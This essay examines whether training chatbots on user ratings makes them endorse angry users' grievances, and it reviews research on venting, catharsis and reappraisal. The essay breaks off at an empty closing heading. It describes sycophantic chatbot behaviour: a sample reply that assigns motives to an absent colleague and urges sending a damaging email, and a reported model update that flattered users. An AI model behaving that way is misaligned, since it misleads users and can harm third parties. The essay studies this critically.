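# Does training on user approval teach AI models to encourage venting?

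## Venting, reappraisal and learning from user ratings

Venting is expressing anger or distress to release it, without trying to change how one sees the event that caused it. Many people now vent to chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as to friends. Companies train these chatbots partly on what users approve of, and an angry person may well prefer a listener who agrees. If venting does little to calm people down, this training could produce chatbots that people like venting to but that don't help them much in getting over their anger.

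### One message and three replies

In an invented but ordinary case, Maya writes to a chatbot at eleven at night. Her colleague Tom has presented her forecast, which took her three weeks, to the whole department without her name on the slides, and their manager thanked him for it. The day before the presentation, Tom had offered to merge everybody's slides into one deck. Maya writes that she is shaking and is going to email the department tonight with all her drafts attached, so that everyone can see what kind of person he is.

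The chatbot could offer validation, which means telling someone that their feeling is understandable. It could write, "You did three weeks of work and someone else got the thanks. Of course you're furious." This reply takes no position on the email or on whether Tom meant to steal anything.

It could open with the same words and continue: "He knew exactly what he was doing. People like that count on you staying quiet. Send it." This adds endorsement to the validation. Endorsement is agreement with someone's account of what happened, who is to blame or what to do about it. This reply endorses all three and adds a motive that Maya never mentioned.

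After the same opening, the reply could instead continue, "You say Tom merged everyone's slides the day before. Could the names have dropped out then? It might be worth asking him before you write to the department." This invites cognitive reappraisal, which means changing an emotion by reinterpreting the event that caused it. If Maya comes to think that Tom was careless and then too embarrassed to correct the manager in public, she will probably still be annoyed, but less than if she thought he had taken the credit on purpose. Reappraisal doesn't have to excuse the other person. She could still believe that Tom did it deliberately but decide that one meeting matters less than it seemed to at eleven at night, since she can show the manager her drafts in the morning.

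In everyday speech "validating" covers both sympathy and agreement, and the two are easy to confuse because a reply that agrees with the user can sound just as warm as one that only sympathises. But a chatbot's reply can contain one without the other. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other language models then scored the nearly 9,000 replies on nine behaviours.

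Statistically, the behaviours fell into three groups. Soothe covers validation, calming and reassurance about the person's worth. Reframe covers reappraisal, explanations of why people react as they do, and gentle pushback. Endorse covers agreeing with the user's account of causes, agreeing with the user's moral verdict on other people, and intensifying the emotion. The correlation between Endorse and Soothe was 0.04, so whether a reply is comforting barely predicts whether it takes sides. The endorsing behaviours were also rarer, each appearing in 19% to 40% of replies, compared with 80% to 93% for the soothing ones.

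Endorsement is not always wrong, since Tom may be a thief. Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can be right for someone who has suffered unfair treatment. They see the problem in replies that treat an uncertain interpretation as settled, and a chatbot that has heard only Maya's side will usually be dealing with an uncertain interpretation. Researchers define social sycophancy as a model's excessive affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image, so affirmation alone does not qualify.

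Suppose Maya shuts the laptop and lies awake replaying the meeting and working out why Tom did it. She is ruminating, which means going over the provocation and its causes repeatedly. Rumination often accompanies venting, but a person can vent once and then let the matter go, or brood for a month without telling anyone. If Maya instead stays online, and the chatbot keeps asking what else Tom has done while she keeps supplying examples, the exchange has become co-rumination, in which two parties dwell on one party's problem together, supportively but without moving on.

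Any of the three replies might bring Maya relief, meaning that she feels better right after talking. She can feel relief without recovery, which is a lasting fall in the event's emotional impact. If she had recovered, seeing Tom's name in her inbox next week would hardly upset her.

### Where the catharsis idea comes from

The Greek word *katharsis* means cleansing or purging. Aristotle used it in the *Poetics* for tragedy's effect on an audience through pity and fear, and in the *Politics* for the effect of sacred music on excitable people, who come away as if they had taken medicine. None of his surviving works fully explains the term, and scholars still disagree about whether he meant that the emotions are purged, purified or clarified. In both works he was describing the effects of watching or listening, which is different from advising an angry person to hit something.

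The idea reached medicine through the German-speaking world, where the philosopher Jakob Bernays had prompted a wave of writing about catharsis with his books on Aristotle's view of drama. In the 1890s Sigmund Freud, who had married Bernays's niece, and his mentor, the physician Josef Breuer, described their treatment of hysteria. Doctors then used this diagnosis for symptoms such as paralysis and convulsions when they could find no bodily cause. Freud and Breuer reported that a symptom vanished once a patient under hypnosis recalled the event behind it, felt the original emotion again and talked it through. They also reported that recalling the event without the emotion achieved almost nothing.

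Breuer and Freud's explanation was that an emotion with no outlet stays attached to the memory. People remember an insult they answered, even if only in words, differently from one they swallowed. For the full cathartic effect they thought a person needed an adequate reaction, and their example of one was revenge, though speech could stand in for it nearly as well. (Maya's email would count as both.)

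The same text describes another way for the feeling to fade, which popular versions have mostly left out. Breuer and Freud wrote that a healthy person can correct the memory of a grievance by putting the facts right or reflecting on their own worth, and that the emotion then goes away without any discharge. This is very close to what psychologists now call reappraisal.

The hydraulic model of anger, which grew out of Freud's ideas, became popular. In this model, frustration produces anger, which builds up inside a person like fluid under pressure, and a person who never lets any out will eventually explode. The model leads easily to the catharsis hypothesis, that expressing anger discharges it and so lowers later anger and aggression.

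By the end of the twentieth century, the idea that venting reduces anger had become common sense, at least in America. The psychologist Bushman's examples in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* include a film psychiatrist who tells a gangster to hit a pillow, a Missouri billboard recommending that people hit pillows or walls instead of their children, and a 1993 self-help book whose author advises readers to picture the offender's face on the pillow while they punch it. A toy catalogue sold an inflatable target with a clear pocket for a photograph. The book and the toy both combine venting with rumination. When Bushman tested that combination on students with a punching bag, they ended up angrier than students who had sat quietly.

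### How a chatbot learns from ratings

A chatbot begins as a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. Given Maya's message, a base model might continue it with another furious paragraph, because it hasn't yet been trained to answer. Developers then train it further, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how that company does this.

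The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. It is then trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the training system rates each reply, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Repeated over many prompts, this process shapes much of how the chatbot comes across to users.

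Some of the ratings come from people. Preference data are records of which of two or more replies a person chose, or whether they gave a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A paid rater might compare the endorsing reply to Maya with the reappraising one and click on the one they think is better, or Maya might tap the thumbs-up herself.

Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. They train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of replies where a person chose one over the other. For each pair, developers adjust the reward model so that it gives the chosen reply a higher score than the rejected one. After enough pairs, it can score replies that nobody has rated, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot.

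The data used to train a reward model records which reply a person preferred, but not why. The model learns to give higher scores to replies with whatever features the preferred ones tended to share, which might be accuracy, warmth or length. If, across thousands of different grievances, raters chose the reply that blamed an absent colleague slightly more often than the alternative, blaming the colleague will raise the score a little. The chatbot's training then pushes repeatedly towards higher scores, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot.

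Whether that happens depends on what else goes into the rating. OpenAI says it combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules and liked by users, and the result depends on how these are weighted. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It withdrew the update within days, after finding that the new model flattered people and was, among other things, "fueling anger".

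The timing of ratings is also a problem. Users click thumbs-up seconds after the reply, and paid raters judge it on the spot. These ratings can reflect the user's relief, or a rater's guess at it, but any recovery happens later, when nobody is collecting ratings.

Ratings can also come from another AI system. A developer gives a language model a set of written principles and two replies, and asks which reply fits the principles better. These answers can be used in training instead of human choices or in addition to them. A constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train and judge a model's behaviour. Anthropic uses that word for its own document, and OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. For a case like Maya's, a principle might be to acknowledge the feeling without guessing at the motives of people who are not in the conversation. An AI judge applying it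 should mark down the endorsing reply even if Maya would have loved it. But somebody has to write the right principle, and the judge is itself a language model that probably learned from human ratings, so it may have the same bias the principle was meant to correct.

### How many people do this

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary widely with who is asked and how. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The share is higher among young Americans. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to one for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. But Dolan's *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026)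 describes a survey of more than 24,000 students in England in which only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since a teenager who complains to a chatbot about a teacher might not think of it as mental health support.

According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 27% of online American adults use AI for social or emotional purposes. Of those, 26% have talked to it about problems in their work relationships, which is about one in fourteen of all online American adults.

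Of the young people in the RAND survey who had used chatbots this way, 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that the figure may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter rather than the quality of the advice. Most of them (63%) had told nobody about it, so no friend or parent could give a second opinion on the chatbot's advice.

### Four links

The suspicion that training on approval teaches chatbots to encourage venting rests on four separate claims, and any of them could be false.

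1. Venting does not help. If letting anger out did calm people, a chatbot that invited more of it would be doing them a favour. The claim could also be half true: venting might be useless against a punching bag and useful with the right listener.
2. People approve of replies that encourage venting. Perhaps they don't. Ordinary raters in the study by Chi and colleagues found friend-style replies, which endorsed more, about as helpful as therapist-style ones, and they often failed to notice endorsement at all. But those raters were reading strangers' troubles. Maya, rating a reply about Tom, might choose differently.
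3. Training picks up that approval. Human ratings are one signal among several, and a developer who gives enough weight to the others may cancel the lean.
4. The trained model's replies affect users. Chi and colleagues measured what the replies contained and did not follow what they did to anyone. Maya might read the endorsing reply, feel briefly pleased and go to bed. She might also send the email.

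The remedy depends on which claim fails. If raters like endorsement, asking more raters will only confirm that preference, and the correction has to come from something other than their approval. If they merely overlook it, training them to spot it could be enough. Even if venting turned out to be good for Maya, that would not justify the endorsing reply's advice to send the email, because the email would do Tom the same damage no matter how much better she felt after writing it.

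## Whether venting reduces anger

Experiments give little support to the idea that letting anger out gets rid of it. The results are more mixed on whether venting makes anger worse. It did in some well-known laboratory studies, but the average effect across the wider research is close to zero. Most of that research is about punching, running or cycling. Only a few studies look at people putting a grievance into words, as Maya does when she writes to a chatbot.

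### The punching-bag experiment

Bushman ran his experiment on 600 psychology students at Iowa State University, half men and half women. Each student wrote a one-paragraph essay defending their position on abortion, and the experimenter took it away, supposedly to be marked by another student, who did not exist. Every essay came back with terrible marks and the handwritten comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!"

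Bushman then divided the students at random into three groups of 200. The first group hit a punching bag for as long as they liked while thinking about their critic, whose supposed photograph was shown on a monitor. The second group hit the same bag while thinking about getting fit and looking at a picture of someone exercising. The third group sat quietly for two minutes while the experimenter pretended to fix the critic's computer.

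Bushman measured anger by asking the students how well 15 words, such as "angry", "annoyed" and "furious", described them at that moment. They rated each word from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely), so totals could range from 15 to 75. He measured aggression with a reaction-time game that the students played against the critic. Whenever the critic lost a round, the student could blast the critic with noise, choosing its loudness and length. Bushman combined loudness and length into a single score, with the average student at zero.

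| Group | Anger (15 to 75) | Aggression (average 0) | Positive mood (10 to 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat quietly | 26.25 | −0.21 | 29.61 |
| Hit the bag, thought about fitness | 27.32 | 0.01 | 29.71 |
| Hit the bag, thought about the critic | 29.78 | 0.21 | 30.11 |

The students who hit the bag while thinking about the critic ended up angrier than those who sat quietly, by 0.31 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. With a gap of 0.31, a randomly chosen student from the first group would be angrier than a randomly chosen student from the second about 59% of the time.

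Students who thought about the critic were also angrier than those who thought about fitness (by 0.22) and more aggressive than those who sat quietly (by 0.30). All three differences were statistically significant, so chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The fitness group did not differ significantly from the quiet group in anger, or from either of the other groups in aggression. Positive mood was about the same in all three groups, so venting did not noticeably improve it.

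Bushman concluded that doing nothing works better than venting. That fairly describes the two extreme groups, but the experiment had no group that sat still and thought about the critic, so we can't tell whether hitting the bag did any harm beyond that of brooding. The fitness group's scores suggest that punching by itself did little, though the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Bushman calculated that he would have needed 400 students in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2. For people who complain to chatbots, the brooding matters more than the punching, because typing out a grievance requires thinking about it.

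The anger in this experiment was mild on average. Even the angriest group averaged just under 2 out of 5 per word, where 2 means "a little". A stranger's rude comment on a one-paragraph essay is a much smaller injury than losing the credit for three weeks of work. Blasting someone with noise in a game that invites players to do so is also an odd stand-in for sending an email that could damage a colleague's career.

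Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the punching-bag experiment. Older evidence points the same way. For example, in a 1959 experiment by Hornberger, people who hammered nails for ten minutes after an insult were then more hostile to the person who had insulted them than people who hadn't hammered. But Bushman wrote or co-wrote much of the modern research, so confirmation from other laboratories would be valuable. Journals have also retracted some of his papers on other subjects. Retraction Watch's *Prominent video game-violence researcher loses another paper to retraction* (2018) covers one that duplicated material the same journal had already published. These concerns are a reason not to rely on a single experiment, but they aren't evidence against the punching-bag result.

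### The average across 154 studies

In *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) pooled the results of 154 studies with 10,189 participants to estimate average effects. They sorted activities by whether they raise or lower arousal, meaning bodily activation such as a faster heartbeat. Meditation and slow breathing lower it, while jogging and hitting things raise it.

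They expressed each result as Hedges's *g*. Researchers calculate it by subtracting a comparison group's average score from the average score of the people who did the activity, then dividing by the standard deviation. They also make a small correction because small samples exaggerate effects. A negative *g* means the activity was associated with less anger, hostility or aggression.

Calming activities reduced anger, with an average *g* of −0.63 and a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.82 to −0.43. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who did a calming activity ended up less angry than about 74% of the comparison group. Arousing activities had little or no effect on average, with a *g* of −0.02 and an interval from −0.13 to 0.09.

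Popular accounts of the review have blurred the difference between venting having no effect on anger and venting increasing it. PsyPost reported that venting "increased anger and aggression". VCU Magazine, from the university where Kjærvik now works, was closer to the data when it listed punching and kicking objects as "ineffective" and used "negative" only for jogging. The estimate for punching or kicking an object was −0.13, a slight decrease in anger, but it rests on only seven results and isn't statistically significant.

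The average of −0.02 also covers very different activities. Jogging raised anger (*g* = 0.71) and ball sports lowered it (−0.36). Kjærvik and Bushman attributed 93 of the results to non-aggressive activities such as cycling, and only 31 to aggressive ones such as kickboxing or smashing things in a rage room. Their breakdown by type of activity has no category for talking or writing about what made someone angry. So the best-known number in this field is mostly a finding about exercise, and it doesn't measure what happens when people complain.

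Arousing activities appear to backfire in parts of the data. They raised anger and aggression among students (*g* = 0.33) but lowered them among everyone else (−0.18). Laboratory studies averaged 0.26, just short of significance, and field studies averaged −0.17. Bushman's 2002 experiment tested students in a laboratory, so it belongs to both groups with the worse results. It's hard to know why the results differ. Students may react differently, but a laboratory study is also more likely to test a single session of an unusual activity, and a field study a term of football with friends. Kjærvik and Bushman also found considerable publication bias in their breakdowns of the arousing activities, so the published results may not represent all the research.

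Slow breathing may well help Maya at eleven at night, but the evidence for that is weaker than the −0.63 figure for calming activities suggests. When researchers had provoked people beforehand, calming activities averaged only −0.22, with an interval that just reaches zero. The larger reductions came from people who had not just been provoked, many of them in programmes lasting weeks. The benefit also appears mainly when people rate themselves (−0.68). When someone else rated them, the average was −0.10 and not significant.

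### Putting anger into words

The classic field study of spoken venting is *Effects of Content of Verbal Aggression on Future Verbal Aggression* (1975), by Ebbesen, Duncan and Konečni. They interviewed engineers and technicians who had good reason to be angry because their employer had just laid them off. The interviewer steered some of them towards criticising the company and others towards criticising their supervisors, with questions such as how the company had treated them unfairly. On a questionnaire afterwards, the men who had criticised the company were more hostile to it than those who had not, and the same was true of supervisors.

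This study answers several objections to the punching-bag research, because its participants were adults with a real grievance who vented by talking. But the interviewer asked leading questions, so the study can't separate the effect of venting from the effect of someone repeatedly asking for more complaints. (A chatbot that asks Maya what else Tom has done acts much like the interviewer.) The men may also have remembered more of the company's faults by the end of the interview, in which case their harsher view of it could have been better informed.

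*Hostility Reduction and Performance*, an older experiment on hostility towards a teacher, had a comparison group that was asked no such questions. It tested two ways of letting people express their hostility, one of them a rating scale, and both left people more hostile than the comparison group. An explanation worked best, which fits the idea that reappraisal helps.

In a more recent study, *The effect of aggressive fantasizing on aggressive inclinations*, Twardawski, Angerl and Lobbestael (2024) recruited 245 adults, with an average age of 34, who were still upset about someone treating them very unfairly in the past two years. All of them listened to a recording that took them back through the event to its worst moment. Half then imagined confronting the person and letting out all their anger, with shouting, insults and threats. The other half imagined a calm conversation in which they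 described what the person had done, how it had made them feel and what they needed, and then asked for something, such as an apology.

Everyone then answered 12 questions about how angry they would be if they met the person again and how likely they would be to do things like yell or threaten. On a scale from 1 to 6, those who had imagined a tirade averaged 2.12 and those who had imagined the calm conversation averaged 1.62. This difference of 0.69 standard deviations is more than twice the size of Bushman's. The gap between the two groups was larger among people who tend to express anger openly, so venting may be least suitable for the people most drawn to it.

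Twardawski and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result later, and none of them comes from Bushman's laboratory. They found that imagining a tirade was worse than imagining a calm conversation. But they had no group that imagined neither, so we can't tell whether the tirade made people more aggressive or the calm conversation made them less so. They also measured only what people thought they might do, a few minutes after a recording had told them to imagine doing it.

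Online ranting is the form of venting most like typing to a chatbot, but the evidence on it is thin. *Anger on the internet* (2013), by a team led by the psychologist Ryan Martin, reports two studies of websites where anonymous visitors post rants. In the first, visitors said they felt relaxed right after posting, but they also tended to be angrier than most people. The sample was very small. Vice quotes the paper as saying that 24 participants, or 75%, posted rants, which implies a total of about 32. Angry people presumably seek out such sites, so the first study can't show that ranting made anyone angrier. The second found that both reading and writing rants were associated with a worse mood, according to Medical Xpress. Posting may help people feel relaxed without making them less angry in general, but nobody followed these visitors over time to check.

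Writing can help under other conditions. In the 1980s the psychologist James Pennebaker began asking students to spend about 15 minutes a day, for several days, writing about their deepest thoughts and feelings about a traumatic experience. Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 randomised studies of this method, called expressive writing, found a small average benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations across a mix of health and psychological outcomes. That average covers many kinds of distress besides anger.

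Expressive writing resembles venting, but its instructions ask for thoughts as well as feelings, and people write about the same event over several days. Pennebaker found that the people who benefited most tended to use more causal and insight words, such as "because" and "realise", as the days went on. They seem to have been working out a new account of what happened, which venting by definition does not involve.

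Writing about feelings in a single sitting soon after a provocation can instead increase anger. Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998) had students read about a professor who treated a student unfairly and imagine themselves in the student's place. Some then wrote for 20 minutes about their emotions and themselves, while others wrote about dull subjects such as the layout of the local post office. The first group ended up angrier. Sending a chatbot one long message on the night of an insult is more like this experiment than like four days of expressive writing.

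### Why the anger lasts, and when it falls

One explanation for these results is that people rehearse hostile thoughts when they vent. In the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz's theory, aggressive thoughts, angry feelings and impulses to act are linked in memory, so setting off one tends to set off the others. Someone who describes an insult in detail is reminded of earlier insults and possible replies, and so stays angry.

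Another explanation is that venting keeps the body aroused. According to one influential theory, how strongly we feel an emotion depends on how aroused we are, and which emotion we feel depends on how we interpret the situation. Shouting keeps the heart racing, and a person who is thinking about Tom will interpret that as anger at Tom. But physical exertion can't be the whole explanation. In the punching-bag experiment, the fitness group hit the bag more often than the group thinking about the critic (an average of about 128 times versus 112) and still ended up less angry.

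The two explanations fit together if the thoughts sustain the arousal, and some blood pressure experiments suggest that they do. In *Ever at the ready for events that never happen*, Brosschot (2017) describes a comparison in which he and his colleagues raised people's blood pressure to the same level by either annoying them or having them cycle. It came down much faster after cycling. In another laboratory, researchers annoyed people and then distracted half of them with things like colourful posters. The distracted half recovered faster than the rest, who were still going over what had happened.

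The best evidence for catharsis comes from the same line of research. In the 1960s the psychologist Jack Hokanson found that angry people's blood pressure fell faster if they could retaliate against the person who had provoked them. Later experiments, including Brosschot's, found the same effect with retaliation ranging from small electric shocks to a bad performance evaluation. Just knowing that they could retaliate was enough. Hitting a pillow or throwing bottles at a wall did not help.

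Revenge can affect behaviour as well as blood pressure. One of the researchers behind the layoff study also ran laboratory experiments in which students believed they were giving electric shocks to someone who had insulted them. Afterwards they were less aggressive towards that person than equally angry students who hadn't had the chance to retaliate. This is some evidence for catharsis, so Bushman goes too far when he says, in a remark quoted in *It Might Be Time to Rethink How We Handle Anger*, that there is "not a shred of scientific evidence" for it. But the evidence concerns revenge on the person responsible, and an influential 1977 review by Geen and Quanty added that people must believe that person won't hit back.

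None of this makes a good case for venting to a third party. If anything, it suggests that sending the email might calm Maya down more than complaining about Tom would, at least until he replied. But calming down this way has a drawback, because people learn to repeat what brings relief. *Keep Out! Why the “Anger Room” Is Not a Good Place*, from the International Society for Research on Aggression, cites a study in which the people whose heart rate fell most after an aggressive act were also the most aggressive in a later situation. In 1975, the researcher who ran the electric shock experiments similarly predicted that revenge could reduce a person's aggression that day and still make them more aggressive in the long run.

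### Why people go on believing in it

In 1999, Bushman, Baumeister and Stack tested whether venting works as a placebo, reducing anger in people who expect it to. They found that this expectation made people want to vent but didn't make venting work. *Despite Popular Myth That "Venting" Reduces Anger, There Is No Scientific Basis*, a press release, summarises their two experiments. In the first, 360 students read a fake news report that either praised catharsis or debunked it, and the researchers then angered half of them. The angry students who had read the praise were the keenest to hit a punching bag. In the second, about 700 other students received an insult, and some of them hit the bag before playing the noise-blast game. Those who had read the praise and then hit the bag were more aggressive afterwards than those who had read the debunking.

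Belief in catharsis seems to push angry people towards other aggressive outlets too. Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips found in 2001 that people they had persuaded of the value of venting responded more aggressively to insulting criticism. The effect disappeared when people took a pill they were told would freeze their mood, apparently because they no longer expected lashing out to make them feel better. Association for Psychological Science's *The ignorant and the furious* describes a later study by Bushman and Whitaker, in which angry students were more likely to want violent video games, but only if they believed in catharsis. The journal later issued a correction to Bushman and Whitaker's paper.

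People may keep believing that venting reduces anger because it often makes them feel better for a while. In *Emotional Regulation of Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations*, strongly provoked junior high school students felt fewer negative emotions and more positive ones right after taking their aggression out on someone else. This conflicts with the punching-bag experiment, where mood did not improve, but fits what the visitors to rant sites reported.

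Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021), in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, looked at how a good mood might mislead players into believing that violent games get rid of aggression. They surveyed regular players before and after each gaming session for two weeks. Playing improved the players' mood, and the more it did so, the more they held this belief, even after the researchers accounted for how aggressive the players actually felt. Violent games did not leave players with less aggression than other games in either of the paper's two studies. In one, players of violent games tended to report more aggressive feelings afterwards, and in the other, the violence of the game made no difference.

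Chatbot users who make the same mistake would give a sincere thumbs-up to a reply that had only cheered them up.

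## How a listener's reply changes the effect of venting

Most people vent to somebody, and the reply they get appears to matter more than the venting itself. In a Belgian experiment, talking to a sympathetic friend made people feel less lonely but no less upset. Talking to a friend who helped them see things differently left them less upset, and the difference remained two days later. Yet angry people tend to say they would prefer sympathy. There is less evidence on anger than on distress in general, and some of it conflicts.

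### Why talking is not enough

People share 80% to 95% of their emotional experiences with someone, according to Rimé, Paez and colleagues in *The Social Sharing of Emotions in Interpersonal and in Collective Situations*. In a survey described by Zech, Rimé and Nils (2004) in *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects*, 89% of 1,024 laypeople agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief.

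Zech and Rimé (2005), in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, ran two experiments on that question. In one, people spent 20 minutes telling an interviewer about the most upsetting event of their lives, concentrating on either the facts or their feelings, while a comparison group talked about something trivial. In the other, student interviewers met volunteers who had recently been through something they hadn't got over. Some talked about that event for half an hour. The rest talked about a different emotional event or something trivial, or did not talk at all.

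The emotional impact of the events faded over time in every group, and no faster for the people who had talked about their feelings. But those people thought the session had done them more good. Zech and colleagues report that in the second experiment, these participants found it more relieving and more useful for putting their thoughts in order than the comparison groups did.

The same gap appears with psychological debriefing, a group session held soon after a disaster or other traumatic event, in which people describe in detail what they went through. Rimé and colleagues cite reviews of controlled trials that found no reduction in trauma symptoms, and some studies found harm. Participants still generally called the sessions useful.

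Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at the University of Louvain who worked on much of this research, tries to explain the gap with a model set out in *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012). In this model, a bad experience keeps coming back to mind as long as three things stay the same: the goal it blocked, the expectation it broke and the person's first interpretation of it. Maya still wants credit for her forecast, she had assumed that colleagues don't steal from each other, and she believes that Tom did. If she tells the story while all three are unchanged, she will get angry again. To recover, she has to do what Rimé calls cognitive work, such as giving up the goal or finding another way to understand what happened.

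Upset people also feel anxious, insecure and helpless, and comfort from someone close eases those feelings. Rimé calls replies that offer comfort and understanding "socio-affective". He expects them to bring relief and closeness but not recovery. The relief wears off within hours, and then the person wants to talk again. People have trouble telling relief from recovery, so they credit the talking with both.

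In ordinary conversations, comfort usually crowds out cognitive work. People do most of their talking soon after the event, when they are least willing to reconsider it. Listeners don't push them to, either. The more intense the story, the less listeners say and the more they touch or hug the speaker. (A chatbot can't hug anyone, so whatever comfort it gives has to be in words.)

### Four kinds of conversation about a film

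Nils and Rimé tested the model with 89 psychology students, each of whom brought a friend, partner or sibling to the laboratory. The guest watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film alone. It showed cruelty to animals at livestock markets, scenes from Nazi concentration camps and testimony from two teenage victims of child prostitution. Then the student came in and talked with the guest for five to ten minutes.

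While the film was running, the students had read instructions for the conversation. About half had to be empathic, and the others had to stay detached. Within each group, some had to reframe the film in a positive way, and the others had to keep their opinions to themselves. The reframing students pointed out that pictures like these had helped bring about tougher laws on sex tourism, the closure of the markets and the trial of Nazis at Nuremberg. They also reminded their guests that people develop vaccines and help the homeless. This 2×2 design lets researchers measure the effects of empathy and reframing separately and see whether either changes the effect of the other.

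Right after the conversation, the guests rated how much the film had upset them. Two days later, 81 of them came back, watched it again and gave a new rating. The second viewing tested their recovery, much as seeing Tom's name in her inbox next week would test Maya's.

| The student was | Upset after talking (1 to 10) | Upset after second viewing (1 to 10) | Loneliness after talking (20 to 100) | Benefit, rated two days later (1 to 7) |
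|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic and reframed | 6.50 | 6.09 | 29.78 | 4.62 |
| Empathic, gave no opinion | 7.55 | 7.15 | 31.45 | 4.47 |
| Detached and reframed | 5.82 | 5.30 | 35.05 | 4.23 |
| Detached, gave no opinion | 6.65 | 7.02 | 35.13 | 3.70 |

At the second viewing, guests whose friends had reframed the film averaged 5.70 for upset, compared with 7.08 for the others, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. They also had a somewhat kinder view of human nature, which fits Rimé's idea that recovery involves repairing broken expectations. Both differences had already appeared right after the conversation.

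Empathy made people more upset at first (7.01, compared with 6.23 with a detached friend), but this difference had disappeared two days later. Right after the conversation, people with an empathic friend also felt closer to that friend and less lonely, but these benefits were gone by the second session too.

Reframing worked about as well from a warm friend as from a cool one, which suggests that a listener can offer both company and help. But with only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an interaction between empathy and reframing.

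The ratings of benefit are the most relevant result for chatbots. Guests rated how far the conversation had made them feel better, given them a different perspective and reduced their negative feelings. Those with an empathic friend averaged 4.51 and those with a detached one 3.96, a difference just short of statistical significance. Reframing had no significant effect on the ratings, even though two of the three questions were about what reframing had achieved. Guests whose friends had only sympathised rated the conversation slightly higher than guests whose friends had reframed the film in a detached way, but the film upset them almost two points more when they saw it again.

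Nils and Rimé conclude that their results disprove the belief that venting helps. That goes too far, because everyone in their experiment talked. It can show which kind of listener is better, but not whether talking is better than keeping quiet. In two earlier film experiments with a silent comparison group, people who had talked felt less stressed, or more positive, when they saw the film again.

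The students' instructions also limit what we can infer about Maya from the experiment. All the reframing students, even the detached ones, had to say that the guest's emotions were "completely normal and legitimate" before reframing the film, so nobody tested reframing without validation. Endorsement wasn't tested either, because the empathic students who did not reframe had to keep their opinions to themselves. And a lot of the reframing consisted of good news that the guests may not have known, whereas a chatbot has no news about Tom.

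Another problem is that the film shows terrible things happening to other people, so it probably causes more horror and pity than personal anger. The guests weren't deciding whether to forgive someone like Tom or send an email.

Still, an earlier experiment that Nils and Rimé describe gives the main result some support. In 2004, Lepore and colleagues had women at universities in the United States and Spain watch a distressing film twice, two days apart. In between, some talked to a listener who validated their reactions, some talked to a listener who challenged them by offering a less bleak view of things, some talked alone, and some did not talk. Only the women with the challenging listener recovered clearly better than those who did not talk.

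### What angry people want to hear

Pauw, Sauter and colleagues (2017), in *Sense or sensibility?*, asked 276 adults to imagine an upsetting situation and then telling a friend about it over the phone. In the situation designed to cause anger, someone had borrowed the participant's car and not returned it in time for an important job interview. Each participant read four replies and rated how desirable, effective and appropriate they were. One reply offered comfort, one offered a more positive way of looking at the situation, and two offered both, in opposite orders.

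People who imagined being angry or sad liked the reply that only offered reframing least. Those who imagined worry or regret minded it much less. For anger, comfort alone scored higher than comfort combined with reframing. In a second study, 187 other adults read new scenarios, and the anger scenario was a false accusation of betraying someone's trust. Comfort alone and the two combinations scored about the same for anger, and reframing alone again scored lowest.

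Pauw and colleagues think the reason may be certainty. Angry people are sure that someone else is to blame, so they see little need for another point of view. Worried people don't know what will happen and may welcome a more hopeful view.

They also cite a 2007 study by Wetzer and colleagues, who compared what people want from listeners when they are angry and when they regret something. People who felt regret tended to want advice and reappraisal, while angry people tended to want validation and a listener who would be aggressive about the other person. This last wish is for endorsement, which Maya would get from the reply telling her that people like Tom count on her staying quiet.

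Participants in both studies by Pauw and colleagues were guessing how they would feel about a reply, and someone who is actually furious may react differently. If the guesses are roughly right, a chatbot can reframe an angry user's situation and keep their goodwill as long as it also sympathises. The order may not matter much. Sympathy followed by reframing scored better than the reverse in the first study, but only for a scenario about a generally bad day, and the order made no difference in the second study. Nils and Rimé suggest a longer gap, with comfort soon after the event and reframing later, when the person is more ready for it, but they did not test this.

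Human listeners often assume that the speaker wants comfort. In *I hear you (not)* (2018), Pauw and colleagues asked people to describe a worry to an imagined friend, telling some to seek comfort and others to seek a different perspective. The comfort seekers named more emotions, while the others said more about how they saw the situation. In two further experiments, listeners did not notice the difference and thought that speakers mainly wanted comfort either way. A paid rater reading a stranger's message to a chatbot could easily assume the same.

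### Replies to anger

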